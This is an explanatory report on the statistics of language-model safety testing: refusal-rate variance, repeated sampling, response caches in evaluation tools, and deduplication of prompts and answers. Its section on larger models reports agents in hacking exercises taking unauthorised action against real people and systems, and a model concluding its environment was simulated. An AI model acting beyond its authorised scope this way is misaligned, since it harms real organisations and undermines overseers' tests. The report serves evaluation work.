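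Results vary more between runs when tests are smaller. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts per condition. Re-running a condition changed the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts by 1 to 6 percentage points. When they simulated four identical models, the highest and lowest refusal rates typically differed by 4 to 10 points by chance. A single run of this size can reveal a large difference between models, but a ranking based on a few points may change when the test is repeated.

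Single passes are poor at finding which prompts can fail. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and two smaller models on 90 safety prompts at temperature 0. For every model, more prompts had failed at least once after 100 runs than after three. This would happen even if the failure probabilities were the same in both tests. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of getting through three runs without a failure, but only a 0.6% chance of getting through 100.

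A companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), reports that 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures in three runs, and concludes that such shallow tests systematically underestimate risk. They do underestimate how many prompts can fail, but they don't systematically underestimate the average failure rate, because the estimate of that rate is correct on average even with one run per prompt.

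Broadwater's results also depend on what counts as a failure. The main definition includes gibberish, which made up 6.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's responses at temperature 0. Under this definition, the model failed 7.8% of the time, but only 1.3% of its responses were harmful. As in Larsen's study, more randomness did not lead to more failures. When the temperature was raised to 0.8, GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate fell from about 8% to 3%, and the other three models' rates stayed roughly the same.

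The choice of evaluator is especially important when a prompt counts as a failure after a single unsafe answer. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a model answered 50 harmful requests 100 times each at temperature 0.8. A check for common refusal phrases flagged at least one answer as unsafe for every request, while two other automatic evaluators did so for 80% and 50% of requests. Some of the answers without a refusal phrase were incoherent. If an evaluator wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 safe answers.

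### Larger and newer models

The evidence on the leading models of 2026 comes mainly from tests of agents, not of single refusals. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise that AISI carried out in July 2026 with seven models and two simulated networks. The agents had internet access, and the developers' usual safeguards were off. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. One of these was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other nine were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, or 21%, so a single run of that model would probably not have revealed the problem.

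The 21% is only a rough estimate of the chance of such behaviour in a new run, because some runs had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible by legitimate means. The runs were also not independent, because some agents found and used accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left online.

A single run can also make a model look safer than it usually is. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models attacked real systems during tests that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. One internal research model stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company. Anthropic restarted the model from that point many times and let it continue for up to ten actions. It stopped the attack in only 5.5% of these replays. When Anthropic replayed an earlier passage in which the model had concluded that the internet around it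 was simulated, the model reached that conclusion again 75% of the time. The original transcript alone could not show that the first decision was rare and the second was common.

Replays estimate the chance of an action given everything that came before it, which can be very different from the chance in a whole run. Anthropic later replayed the most serious of AISI's runs from a chosen point. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays and three other models did so in 0% to 13%. The 83% applies only to runs that reach that point, and few of AISI's 43 runs may have done so. Anthropic's replays in the September assessment also used another Claude model to invent tool results and a judge to label the outcome, so their percentages include variation from both.

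Anthropic also built a simulated version of one incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. If these rates are right and runs are independent, an evaluator who ran Mythos 5 and Opus 5 once each would have seen Mythos 5 do worse only 56% of the time. The two would have tied 38% of the time, and Opus 5 would have done worse 6% of the time.

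Some tests of large models vary less. *Propensity Inference* (2026) reports how often several models showed unsanctioned behaviour in 11 simulated environments. Claude Opus 4.5 showed none in nine of them and had rates of 6% and 14% in the other two. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rates ranged from 0% to 53%. The researchers varied the conditions within each environment, so an intermediate rate could mean that the model responded to those changes rather than that it behaved unpredictably when the same test was repeated.

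These results support Larsen's finding that one run can misrepresent a model's behaviour, but they do not measure the flip rate for ordinary refusals by a current leading model. Such a model might have fewer borderline prompts than the small models Larsen tested, or its borderline prompts might be on different subjects. Larsen's most reassuring result, 98.7% agreement under greedy decoding, is the least likely to apply to leading models, because evaluators cannot use greedy decoding on models such as GPT-6 Astra.

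## When can a stored response replace a new call to the model?

Safety evaluators need many runs to measure how often a model fails, and each run takes time and money. A response cache saves both by returning a stored output instead of calling the model again. But it can also turn ten runs into ten copies of one run, and evaluators may not be able to tell from the average score.

NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_evaluator.adapters.interceptors.caching_interceptor* (2025) contains a simple response cache for the company's language model testing program. When a request arrives, the program sorts its fields into a fixed order and computes a hash, a short string that identifies the text and serves as the cache key. If a response is already stored under that key, the program returns it without contacting the model. Otherwise, it sends the request to the model and saves the response if the call succeeds.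 By default, the program saves responses but doesn't reuse them, so evaluators have to turn reuse on.

Two requests count as the same if they have the same key. NVIDIA computes the key from the body of the request, which normally contains the model's name, the messages and the settings, but nothing to distinguish the first attempt at a prompt from the tenth. With reuse on, ten identical requests sent one after another produce one call to the model and nine copies of its response. LiteLLM, a single interface to many companies' models, does the same. In an example from LiteLLM's *Caching*, the code sends a request for a joke twice and receives the same joke both times.

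Stored responses may also come from outside the testing program. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, added response caching for identical requests in April 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Evaluators who use such a service need to check its cache settings as well as their own.

### Ten runs from one saved answer

Suppose a model fails a prompt with probability 0.1 and an evaluator tests it ten times. With ten independent calls, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. If the evaluator makes one call and reuses the answer nine times, the ten results all pass or all fail, so the chance is only 0.10.

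The expected failure rate, p, is 10% for both ten fresh calls and ten copies of one stored response. The variance of the measured rate is p(1 − p)/10 = 0.009 with fresh calls and p(1 − p) = 0.09 with copies. The standard deviation is therefore about 9.5 percentage points with fresh calls and 30 percentage points with copies.

If a prompt produces an unsafe answer 10% of the time, an evaluator whose cache returns ten copies of one response will see ten safe answers 90% of the time. Ten independent safe answers would put a 95% upper confidence limit of about 26% on the failure probability, because a prompt that fails more often than that would produce ten safe answers in a row less than 5% of the time. Ten copies of one safe answer are a single observation, which supports an upper limit of only 95%. An evaluator who doesn't know about the cache would report a limit of 26%.

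The error is harder to notice in a large test. If 1,000 prompts each fail 10% of the time, making ten fresh calls per prompt and copying one response ten times will both give an overall failure rate close to 10%. But the fresh calls will produce at least one failure on about 651 prompts, compared with about 100 for the copies. Copying also leaves every prompt with either zero failures or ten. This pattern suggests copying but doesn't prove it, because some models behave this consistently.

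Storing a few answers per prompt only partly solves the problem. Helicone, another service that sits between developers and models, can include a "bucket index" in its cache key to store several responses to one request. If all ten runs in the example used three saved answers, the chance of seeing a failure would be at most 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

### How testing programs handle repeated requests

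One solution is to cache only requests that should give the same output every time, as lmms-eval, an open-source program for testing models on text, images and video, does. According to lmms-eval's *Response Cache*, it treats a request as non-deterministic if the temperature is above zero, the sampling setting is on, or the request asks for more than one output. The cache neither stores nor returns responses to these requests, so repeating one ten times at temperature 1 gives ten newly generated responses.

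This rule treats every other request as deterministic, but Thinking Machines Lab and Larsen found that greedy answers and their safety verdicts can vary too. A cache that replays them would hide this variation. The rule also seems to fail for hosted models that do not accept a temperature. A request to GPT-6 Astra must omit the setting, so it may meet none of the three conditions. Under the documented rule, lmms-eval would then save a randomly sampled answer and replay it as if it were deterministic.

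lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source testing program, makes a similar exception. The code in lm-evaluation-harness' *LM Base Class* bypasses the cache when a setting called `do_sample` is on, and a comment explains that otherwise all the repeated samples would be identical. The code checks only this setting, so a request with a temperature of 1 but no `do_sample` setting would still use the cache. The program also saves sampled outputs without ever reading them back. Each repeat overwrites the one before, so the store cannot serve as a record of the sampled runs.

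In the same code, if ten repeats of a greedy request arrive together, the program looks up all ten before it saves anything, so the first evaluation makes ten calls. The program saves all ten outputs under one key, which keeps only the last. A second evaluation returns ten copies of that output, without any variation the evaluator saw the first time.

Another solution is to number the repeats. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing program, calls each repeat of a test an epoch. According to UK AISI's *Caching*, the cache key contains the model's name and server address, the message history, the epoch number, the generation settings and the available tools. Ten epochs therefore have ten different keys and lead to ten calls, which produce ten independent samples. If the evaluator runs the same test again within a week, the default lifetime of a saved answer, the cache returns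 each epoch's saved answer, so the second run adds no new samples.

Evaluators can remove the epoch number from the key by setting `per_epoch` to false. According to a copy of Inspect's changelog on Safety CLI's website, the option has existed since version 0.3.17. With this setting, all ten epochs share one key, as in the example with ten copies. If several epochs call the model before the first answer is stored, the evaluator could have more than one independent sample, up to ten, without knowing how many.

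The epoch number doesn't distinguish repeated calls within a single epoch. If a test sends the same request twice in that epoch, perhaps to give the model a second try from the same starting point, both calls have the same cache key, so the second returns the stored answer from the first. Two test items with identical text would also share an answer.

promptfoo, another testing program, also keeps a separate set of saved answers for each repeat. Its cache is on by default and lasts two weeks, so a second evaluation replays the first unless the evaluator intervenes. For fresh calls every time, promptfoo's *Caching* recommends switching the cache off whenever the test uses repeats.

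HELM, a testing framework from Stanford University, lets users choose between a stored response and a new call. According to its *Model request API*, each request has an optional field called `random`, and users can expect different responses to the same request if they give this field different values. An evaluator who forgets to change the value may get a stored response. HELM marks each result that came from the cache, so the evaluator can count the new calls afterwards.

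Lighteval, the testing program of the AI company Hugging Face, automatically caches outputs for all its built-in model types. It starts a new cache when the model's weights or the generation settings change. Lighteval's *Caching System* lists no exception for sampled requests, so a second evaluation at temperature 1 presumably returns the outputs of the first. The documented way to get new outputs is to delete the saved files.

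### Keeping a list of answers for each prompt

Refusing to cache sampled requests is safe but wasteful, because answers from one experiment can often be reused in another. *Cache Saver* (Potamitis, Klein et al., 2025) describes a cache that stores a growing list of answers for each prompt. The user assigns a label, called a namespace, to each part of a project that needs independent samples. The cache uses each answer at most once within a namespace but can reuse it in other namespaces.

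Suppose one experiment needs three answers to a prompt and another needs two answers to the same prompt. Cache Saver requests three answers from the model, R1 to R3. It gives all three to the first experiment and R1 and R2 to the second. When a third experiment needs four answers, it receives R1 to R3 and a new one, R4. If the first experiment then needs two more, it receives R4, which it hasn't used yet, and a new one, R5. The three experiments have then received 11 answers in total from the five that the model produced.

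Within each experiment, the answers are independent samples. Between experiments they are not, and whether this helps or hurts depends on the calculation. If A and B are the results of two experiments, the variance of their difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Sharing answers usually makes the covariance positive, which makes the difference between A and B more precise. For example, if an evaluator compares two safety filters on the same ten answers, any difference comes from the filters, whereas with separate answers it could come from luck. A positive covariance increases the variance of the average of A and B, so sharing makes the average less precise. An evaluator who pooled the three experiments above and claimed 11 samples would overstate the evidence, since there are only five.

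Potamitis and colleagues tested Cache Saver on five reasoning methods, such as tree searches, in which a program repeatedly prompts a model for the next step. About half the prompts were duplicates. The cache reduced costs by about 25% on average, and by about 60% when the researchers compared methods or variants of one method.

They also found that average quality over ten runs was about the same with and without the cache, and took this as support for the cache's statistical integrity. This is weak evidence, because quality also stayed the same when they split the test items into smaller namespaces, which allows more reuse and weakens the guarantee of independence. As the ten-run example shows, an average can be unaffected even when independence is completely lost. The better argument for Cache Saver is that its design rules out reuse within a namespace. The researchers suggest that users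 could choose smaller namespaces to save more money, but this would be a bad idea in a test that counts rare failures.

Replaying a list of answers also requires the program to hand them out in the same order. When many requests are in progress at once, their order can change from run to run, so a stored answer may go to a different part of the experiment. Cache Saver sorts the requests in each batch by a fixed identifier, which guarantees the same order only if all the pending requests fit into one batch.

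### Mixing repeated and independent answers

Some programs need the same answer in one place and a new one in another. Dai and colleagues argue that namespaces make this hard to express, because answers are never reused within a namespace. In their own system, Mnimi, the Repeatable and Independent markings described earlier both draw on the same stored list of answers. A use of the model marked Repeatable starts from the top of the list every time, while one marked Independent continues from where the last use stopped.

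One of their examples is a guessing game in which the model chooses a number for a player. Alice plays the first and third games, and Bob plays the second. Each game has three rounds. The first and last ask for a number from 1 to 1000, and the middle one asks for a number from 1001 to 2000. The prompt contains the player's name and the range, so Alice's two ranges have separate lists. Her stored answers are 2, 68, 109 and 12 for the lower range, and 1393 and 1002 for the upper one. Bob's are 297 and 573, and 1740. The markings lead to these results:

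| Marking | Game 1 (Alice) | Game 2 (Bob) | Game 3 (Alice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable | 2, 1393, 2 | 297, 1740, 297 | 2, 1393, 2 |
| Independent | 2, 1393, 68 | 297, 1740, 573 | 109, 1002, 12 |
| Repeatable within a game, Independent between games | 2, 1393, 2 | 297, 1740, 297 | 68, 1002, 68 |

The program produces the last row by putting a temporary Repeatable store on top of an Independent one and starting a new temporary store for every game. Alice takes the number 2 in her first game and reuses it in the last round. In her next game, she takes 68, the first number she hasn't used. A safety evaluator could use the same arrangement to invent a fictional user whose life story stays the same throughout a run but changes from one run to the next.

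Dai and colleagues tried Mnimi on SpecFix, a program that rewrites ambiguous descriptions of programming problems. SpecFix asks a model for a new description and scores it by generating 20 programs and ten tests from it. If the score doesn't improve, SpecFix discards the new description and sends the same request again, for up to three attempts. A cache with one answer per prompt would return the same failed description on every attempt. They therefore marked the rewriting as Independent and the scoring as Repeatable, so that each description always gets the same score.

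They ran this version on 100 problems with GPT-4.1 mini at a temperature of 1. The first run cost $1.10 and included about 29 minutes of waiting for the model. Running it again from the store cost nothing and reproduced every output exactly. Doubling the number of programs cost $1.68 without the store and $0.84 with it, because the model then had to write only the additional programs. Doubling the number of tests cost $1.36 without the store and $0.11 with it. They ran each set-up only once, so the exact savings are uncertain, but replay is almost certainly much cheaper.

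The designs differ in what an evaluator gets from ten sampled repeats of a prompt, and from running the whole evaluation again:

| Design | Ten repeats in one evaluation | Same evaluation run again |
|---|---|---|
| One answer per prompt (LiteLLM, or NVIDIA with reuse on) | One draw and nine copies | Copies of the same draw |
| No caching of sampled requests (lmms-eval, lm-evaluation-harness) | Ten draws | Ten new draws |
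| Numbered repeats (Inspect, promptfoo) | Ten draws | The same ten draws, until they expire |
| Inspect without epoch numbers | Between one and ten draws | Copies of a saved draw |
| Cache Saver with one namespace per evaluation | Ten draws | The same ten draws |
| Mnimi, marked Independent, with answers saved to disk | Ten draws | The same ten draws |

### Valid and invalid uses

An evaluator can safely reuse saved outputs to improve the scoring. For example, if a judge has been labelling polite refusals as harmful, the evaluator can correct the judge's instructions and score the same outputs again. If the judge is consistent, any change in the result comes from the correction. UK AISI recommends Inspect's cache for this kind of work. A change to Lighteval, *Implemented the possibility to load predictions from details files*, lets it load saved outputs and continue the evaluation from there.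 Storing the judge's verdicts as well carries separate risks.

Stored responses are also useful for debugging. If a testing program crashes on one unusual answer, the developer needs that answer again and may wait a long time for the model to repeat it.

A cache also lets an evaluator resume an interrupted test. If a test of 1,000 prompts stops after 600, the evaluator can keep the 600 answers and call the model for the other 400. If the model hasn't changed, the result is as good as that of an uninterrupted test, because each answer counts once. How many answers can be recovered depends on when the program saves them. lmms-eval writes each response to a log on disk before adding it to the cache, and uses the log to restore missing entries after a crash. Bertolotti (2025), in *diskcache for caching*, proposed a new cache for Lighteval that saved outputs only after a whole sampling step had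 finished. Some tasks take hours to reach that point, and a crash before then would lose all the outputs from that step.

Rerunning a test with cached responses can bias the result if the cache leaves out some kinds of answer. promptfoo does not store empty responses, so a rerun replaces them with new draws and keeps everything else. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, refuses in words 70% of the time and returns nothing the other 20%, perhaps because a filter blocked the output. After one rerun, the expected rate of harmful answers is 10% + 20% × 10%, or 12%. This rate approaches 12.5% if the evaluator keeps rerunning the test until no empty answers remain. Recording empty responses as a separate outcome avoids this bias.

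Saved outputs are also needed to audit a past result. An outside reviewer can use them to check the published score without paying for new calls. But a cache is unreliable for this purpose if its entries expire. Inspect keeps entries for one week by default, so they may be gone a month later, but it deletes nothing if the user sets the lifetime to "none". The reviewer also needs to know the model version, the settings and the date. HELM records the time of each request because the model or the software behind a service may change.

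A reviewer who replays the saved answers can't learn whether the result would hold up with new outputs, because the replay will give the same failure rate even if the original evaluator was unusually lucky. To claim a replication, someone has to call the model again, with the cache off or with a new cache.

For the same reason, an evaluator cannot use replayed answers to estimate a flip rate or to simulate an attacker who keeps trying the same jailbreak.

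### When the cache returns the wrong answer

Reuse also fails if the saved answer came from a different request, which happens when the cache key leaves out something that affects the output. In lm-evaluation-harness, the key covers the type of request, the prompt and the settings, but not the model. An evaluator who tests a second model with the same database file would receive the first model's answers and conclude that the two models behave identically.

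An older cache in lmms-eval uses an even shorter key, made up of the task's name and the item number. It keeps separate files for different models, but it still returns the old answers if an evaluator rewrites the prompt or raises the temperature. It also has no documented exception for sampled requests. The newer cache's key also includes the settings and a fingerprint of the task's configuration.

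Even a long cache key can miss new settings. The newer lmms-eval cache includes only the generation settings on a fixed list, such as temperature and maximum length. The list omits reasoning effort, which many current models offer, so if an evaluator changes the effort as a generation setting, the program could return answers generated at the old level. LiteLLM had a similar gap, and CodSpeed's *fix(caching): add Responses API params to cache key allow-list* shows a change that added missing settings for one of OpenAI's interfaces. Hashing the whole request, as NVIDIA does, avoids having to update a list.

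Test items can change as well. Lighteval's *MMLU Redux and Fixing the caching* added a hash of the task's configuration, so Lighteval compares outputs only from the same version of a task. Without the hash, an evaluator could revise a test's instructions and still get answers to the old instructions.

A key can also contain too much. According to Safety CLI, one version of Inspect included each message's identifier in the key, which broke the cache until a later version removed the identifier. Safety CLI also lists another early fix, which stopped Inspect from labelling messages that came from the cache because the label changed the key of the next request. Errors like these mostly waste money on unnecessary calls to the model. They matter more for agents, because a run may take its first step from the cache and then continue with new calls. Such a run shares its opening with an earlier run,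 so it is not an independent sample.

### Changes to the model and its tools

Even a complete key can return an outdated response if the model behind a name changes. Many names are aliases, which the provider can point to a newer version at any time. UK AISI warns that "gpt-5.5" may refer to different versions as OpenAI releases updates, and recommends a dated name such as "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23". If the key contains an alias, an evaluator who tests the model before and after an update may get the old answers both times and find no difference.

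An update in the middle of a test is harder to detect. Suppose the evaluator has saved answers to 600 of 1,000 prompts when the alias moves to a new version. If the old version fails 10% of the time and the new one 2%, the completed test will show a failure rate of about 6.8%, which is not the true rate for either version.

Expiry dates offer little protection against answers from an outdated model. If a provider updates the model an hour after an answer is saved, a cache with a one-week expiry will keep returning that answer for the rest of the week. Expiry can also mix answers from two versions, because Monday's answers expire and are replaced by new calls while Tuesday's remain. It's better to start a new cache for each version and discard the whole old one.

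Some caches put a version number in the key automatically. *Response caching*, from the cloud company CoreWeave, describes a proxy that chooses where to send each request. Its cache key includes the versions of the user's project and routing rules, so different versions never share entries. This protects against changes in the user's own configuration, but the key stays the same when a model's provider makes an unannounced change. Using a dated model name does not solve this if the provider alters the server software or a safety filter around the model.

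The key should also include the tools available to the model. A model with access to a command line may carry out an action it could otherwise only describe, so an answer saved without the tool is not reliable evidence of how the model behaves with it. Inspect's key includes the active tools and the setting that controls whether the model may or must use them.

For agents, the cache also has to save a full record of the tool calls, although replaying the tools' results raises further problems. The older lmms-eval cache keeps only the final message. If an agent deleted someone's files and then wrote a polite summary, rescoring the cached summary could not reveal the harm.

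### Matching by similar meaning

Semantic caches return a saved answer when a new prompt is merely similar to an old one. They convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and search for the closest earlier prompt. LiteLLM offers several semantic caches as well as exact-match ones. Semantic caches can work well for customer service, where many people ask the same question in different words.

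Safety tests often depend on small differences in wording. "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" and "Which cleaning products should I mix to make a toxic gas?" are close in meaning, but a good model answers the first and refuses the second. A semantic cache can make the model appear overcautious by returning the refusal saved for the second question when the first is asked, or dangerous by returning the helpful answer saved for the first when the second is asked. A jailbreak that adds a few words to a request might receive the refusal saved for the original request without ever reaching the model. In a test of whether a model responds consistently to rewordings, the cache could produce perfect consistency by returning the same saved response to each one.

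*Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* reports that semantic caches can return incorrect answers when prompts differ in subtle but important ways. It proposes a cache that learns the pattern linking similar prompts to their responses, then uses that pattern to create a response to a new prompt. This may be more accurate for routine work, but its responses are unsuitable as evidence about a model's safety because the model never produced them.

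Dai and colleagues suggest adding semantic matching to Mnimi while preserving its statistical guarantees. For safety tests, this would require evidence that two prompts have nearly the same output distribution, which similar meaning alone does not provide.

### Prefix caches still produce new outputs

The model still generates a new answer for each call with a prefix cache, unlike with a response cache. Ten runs with prefix caching are therefore still ten draws, apart from the small numerical effects described earlier.

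UK AISI gives an example of a call that involved 13,684 tokens. The server read 11,442 of them from its prefix cache, added 1,711 to the cache and processed another 22 as ordinary input. The model generated 509 tokens of new output. Compared with ordinary input, Anthropic charges about 90% less for tokens read from the cache and 25% more for those added to it, so the input in this example would cost about 75% less than without caching.

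Inspect controls its response cache and prefix caching separately, and Anthropic is the only provider whose prefix cache it can turn off. An evaluator who wants fresh samples can disable the response cache and keep most of the prefix-caching discount on long prompts. That discount varies greatly with the task. In a comparison by Potamitis and colleagues, providers' existing optimizations, including prefix caching, reduced costs by only about 3% on average, compared with 37% for reusing whole responses with Cache Saver.

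## When does removing duplicates change the result?

Evaluators can save work by deleting repeated prompts, merging identical responses, or asking the judge for one verdict on each distinct text. Deleting repeated prompts changes which average the test estimates. Merging identical responses makes the failure rate impossible to calculate unless the evaluator records how many times each response occurred. Using one verdict for all copies of a text doesn't change the expected failure rate, but it makes large errors more likely.

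### Repeated prompts

If prompt i appears nᵢ times in a test set and fails with probability pᵢ, the average failure rate per request is Σ nᵢpᵢ / Σ nᵢ. Removing duplicates gives the K distinct prompts equal weight, so the average becomes (1/K) Σ pᵢ, the failure rate per distinct prompt. The two rates are equal when the number of copies is uncorrelated with the failure probability.

Removing duplicates changes the measured failure rate when how often a prompt appears is related to how often the model fails on it, which is often the case. Consider a log of 1,000 requests in which one jailbreak appears 200 times and the model fails on it 30% of the time. The other 800 requests are all different, and the model fails on them 1% of the time. The expected number of failures is 60 + 8 = 68, so the rate is 6.8%. With duplicates removed, 801 prompts remain and the expected rate is about 1.0%.

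The right figure depends on where the 200 copies came from. If 200 people used the jailbreak, the repetition reflects real use, and 6.8% describes what the model does in practice. If one tester pasted it 200 times, 1.0% is probably closer to what other users experience.

Some tests depend on how often requests occur in real use. In Deployment Simulation, OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last reply and has a new model write its own. It then uses the frequency of bad replies to forecast how often they will occur after release. In a related test, OpenAI regenerated the final reply in about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and compared the rates of 19 kinds of failure with its estimates from private traffic. Removing repeated requests from either sample would distort the results because common requests would be underrepresented.

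Public chat logs contain both kinds of repetition. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* examined 355,575 comparisons from 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. Variations of "hi" made up 2.1% of prompts. Other repeated prompts were popular trick questions, such as how many r's are in "strawberry", which surged when a new model came out. Many repeats came from one user sending the same prompt to several pairs of models. Removing a user's same-day repeats raised the share of unique prompts from 65% to 80%.

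Chatbot Arena caps the number of copies of common prompts instead of removing all duplicates. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) describes a cap of 25 occurrences on the most common 0.1% of prompts, which removed 8.6% of votes. The cap is reasonable for a ranking that greetings would otherwise distort, but a failure rate estimated this way has no clear meaning. In the jailbreak example, a cap of 25 would produce a rate of 1.9%, which is neither the rate per request nor the rate per distinct prompt.

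In a benchmark that researchers wrote or assembled themselves, repetition is usually an accident. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, measured it in AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, by scoring the similarity of each pair. More than 45% of the requests had a near-duplicate at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and more than 11% had one at 0.99. Sets assembled from several sources have the same problem. *Chain of Risk* (2026) pools prompts from seven public collections and removes near-duplicates so that lightly edited attack templates don't give some collections or styles of jailbreak too much weight.

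Golchin and Wetter argue that this duplication can make models look safer than they are. This happens only if models refuse the repeated requests more often than the others, and the effect is limited. Before they altered any wording, attacks on AdvBench succeeded 3.86% of the time on average, or on about 20 of the 520 requests. If removing duplicates left 300 requests, including all 20 successful ones, the rate would rise to only 6.7%. Duplication more certainly reduces precision, because 520 requests with many near-duplicates provide less information about the wider population of attacks than 520 unrelated ones.

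They also say that one response is enough to test a model against each group of duplicates, but it isn't enough for a model whose answers vary, just as one stored answer cannot replace ten runs. An evaluator who removes duplicates should therefore choose the number of runs per prompt deliberately, since the duplicates were providing extra runs by accident.

### How similar is a duplicate?

Exact copies are easy to find, but finding near-duplicates requires a similarity threshold. The usual method converts each prompt to an embedding and measures the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Golchin and Wetter note that no threshold is universally accepted, and their results depend heavily on the choice. About 11% of AdvBench's requests are unique at a threshold of 0.85, compared with almost 89% at 0.99. In an equally large sample of school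 mathematics problems, nearly 94% were unique at 0.85.

A similarity threshold that works for one embedding model may fail for another. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compared three embedding models on medical phrases. The similarity scores were 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96 for "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour", and 0.82, 0.56 and 0.97 for "History of diabetes" and "No history of diabetes". Arena uses a threshold of 0.7 to identify duplicate prompts, a value it chose by reading examples. That threshold would merge the tumour phrases with all three models and the diabetes phrases with two.

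As with semantic caches, such mistakes matter because a small detail can make a request harmful. If the evaluator keeps "How do I pick the lock on my front door?" but removes the same question about a neighbour's front door, the test no longer checks whether the model refuses the second question.

Extra rules can catch some of these cases. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) found that statements scored above 0.95 even when one negated the other or contained a different number, so its system merges two statements only if they also match on negation and numbers. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) uses a second model to check whether each statement implies the other, which separates "30 killed" from "47 killed". Without that check, the share of merged pairs that belonged together fell from 90% to 71%. Neither method was designed for harmful requests,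 and a check on numbers and negation would not detect the neighbour.

Removing duplicates can also group items that match only through other items. *Institutional Books* (2026) removes repeated pages from scanned books, and treats pages A and C as duplicates if both match page B, even when A and C do not match each other. The paper describes this as safe because its similarity threshold is strict. With a looser threshold, an evaluator could group "How do locks work?" with "How do I pick a lock?" because both match "How do lock picks work?", and would then keep only one of the three prompts. Requiring every prompt in a group to match every other prevents this.

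Prompts with the same meaning can have very different failure rates. Zhang and colleagues sent models harmless requests in plain text, then inside an attack template with the letters replaced by look-alike characters. Llama 3.1 8B refused 10% of the plain versions and 99% of the disguised ones. A good embedding model might put each pair close together, but merging them would combine prompts with very different refusal rates.

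A threshold is therefore worth checking against examples. *The New York Times* did this for a system that finds duplicate pages in a large release of documents, described in *Epstein Files Engine* (2026). The check used 400 pairs of pages labeled by journalists' criteria, with extra pairs from around the cutoff of 0.92, where mistakes were most likely. Only 1.4% of the pairs that the system called distinct were duplicates. In a safety test, merging distinct prompts is the worse mistake, so an evaluator should mainly read the pairs that the program would merge. Running both prompts in some of those pairs several times would also show whether their failure rates differ.

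### Identical responses

Merging identical responses causes a different problem, because the evaluator is trying to measure how often each response occurs. Suppose a model answers one prompt 100 times, giving the same refusal 95 times and five different harmful answers once each. Its measured failure rate is 5%. Merging leaves six responses, five of them harmful, so the measured rate rises to 83%.

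The 83% doesn't estimate a fixed property of the model, because it changes with the number of runs. If the model behaved the same way over 1,000 runs, removing duplicates would leave one refusal and 50 harmful answers, so 98% of the distinct answers would be harmful. Removing duplicates can also make the harmful share too low. If the model worded each of its 95 refusals differently but gave the same harmful answer five times, only one of 96 distinct answers would be harmful, or about 1%. The harmful share of a merged set mostly reflects which kind of answer has more varied wording.

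The solution is to store each distinct answer with its count. If answer j occurs nⱼ times, and hⱼ is 1 when it is harmful and 0 otherwise, the failure rate is

Σ nⱼhⱼ / Σ nⱼ

In the example, this is (95 × 0 + 5 × 1)/100, or 5%, the same as before merging. The evaluator reads six texts instead of 100 and loses no information, provided that the 95 refusals came from 95 separate calls. If a response cache produced the copies, the counts don't measure how often the model gives each response.

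### Finding new kinds of failure

Some evaluators care more about listing the ways a model can fail than about measuring how often it fails. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a search for unexpected failures in real conversations that uses users' responses as a clue. Merging duplicates suits this kind of work because another copy of a known failure adds nothing to the list.

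The counts still help the evaluator judge whether the catalogue is complete. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains the Good-Turing estimate, which uses the share of samples that occurred exactly once to estimate the probability that the next sample will be new. In the example, five of the 100 answers occurred once, so the chance that the next answer will be new is about 5%. If the evaluator had merged duplicate answers and discarded the counts, all six distinct answers would appear to have occurred once, and the estimate would be 100%.

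The estimate is rough for small samples. According to a guarantee quoted in the same paper, with 95% confidence the error is at most

1/N + 2.42 √(ln(80)/N)

where N is the number of samples. For 100 samples this is about 52 percentage points, which is no help at all, and for 10,000 it is about five. The error is usually much smaller than the guarantee allows, but an evaluator shouldn't treat a catalogue as nearly complete on the strength of 100 answers.

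The estimate also depends on which answers count as different. The five harmful answers might describe five methods, or one method in five wordings. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) groups outputs by shared words, which leaves paraphrases separate and inflates the number of items seen once. It therefore treats its estimates of novelty as upper bounds.

Grouping answers by meaning would be better, but common tools do it poorly. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested several on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers. A general embedding model gave an average similarity of 0.91 to answers that differed only in the key fact and so contradicted each other. It would therefore group them together. Models trained to detect whether one sentence implies another gave an average of only 0.29 to correct answers of different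 lengths, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence with the same content, so they would separate answers that mean the same thing.

Hoche and colleagues trained a replacement that reads the question along with each answer. When they used disagreement between answers to predict errors, their best version ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one 76% of the time, compared with 68% for the best existing method. It still makes many mistakes, and they trained it on factual questions. Telling a refusal from an answer that refuses and then helps anyway may be harder.

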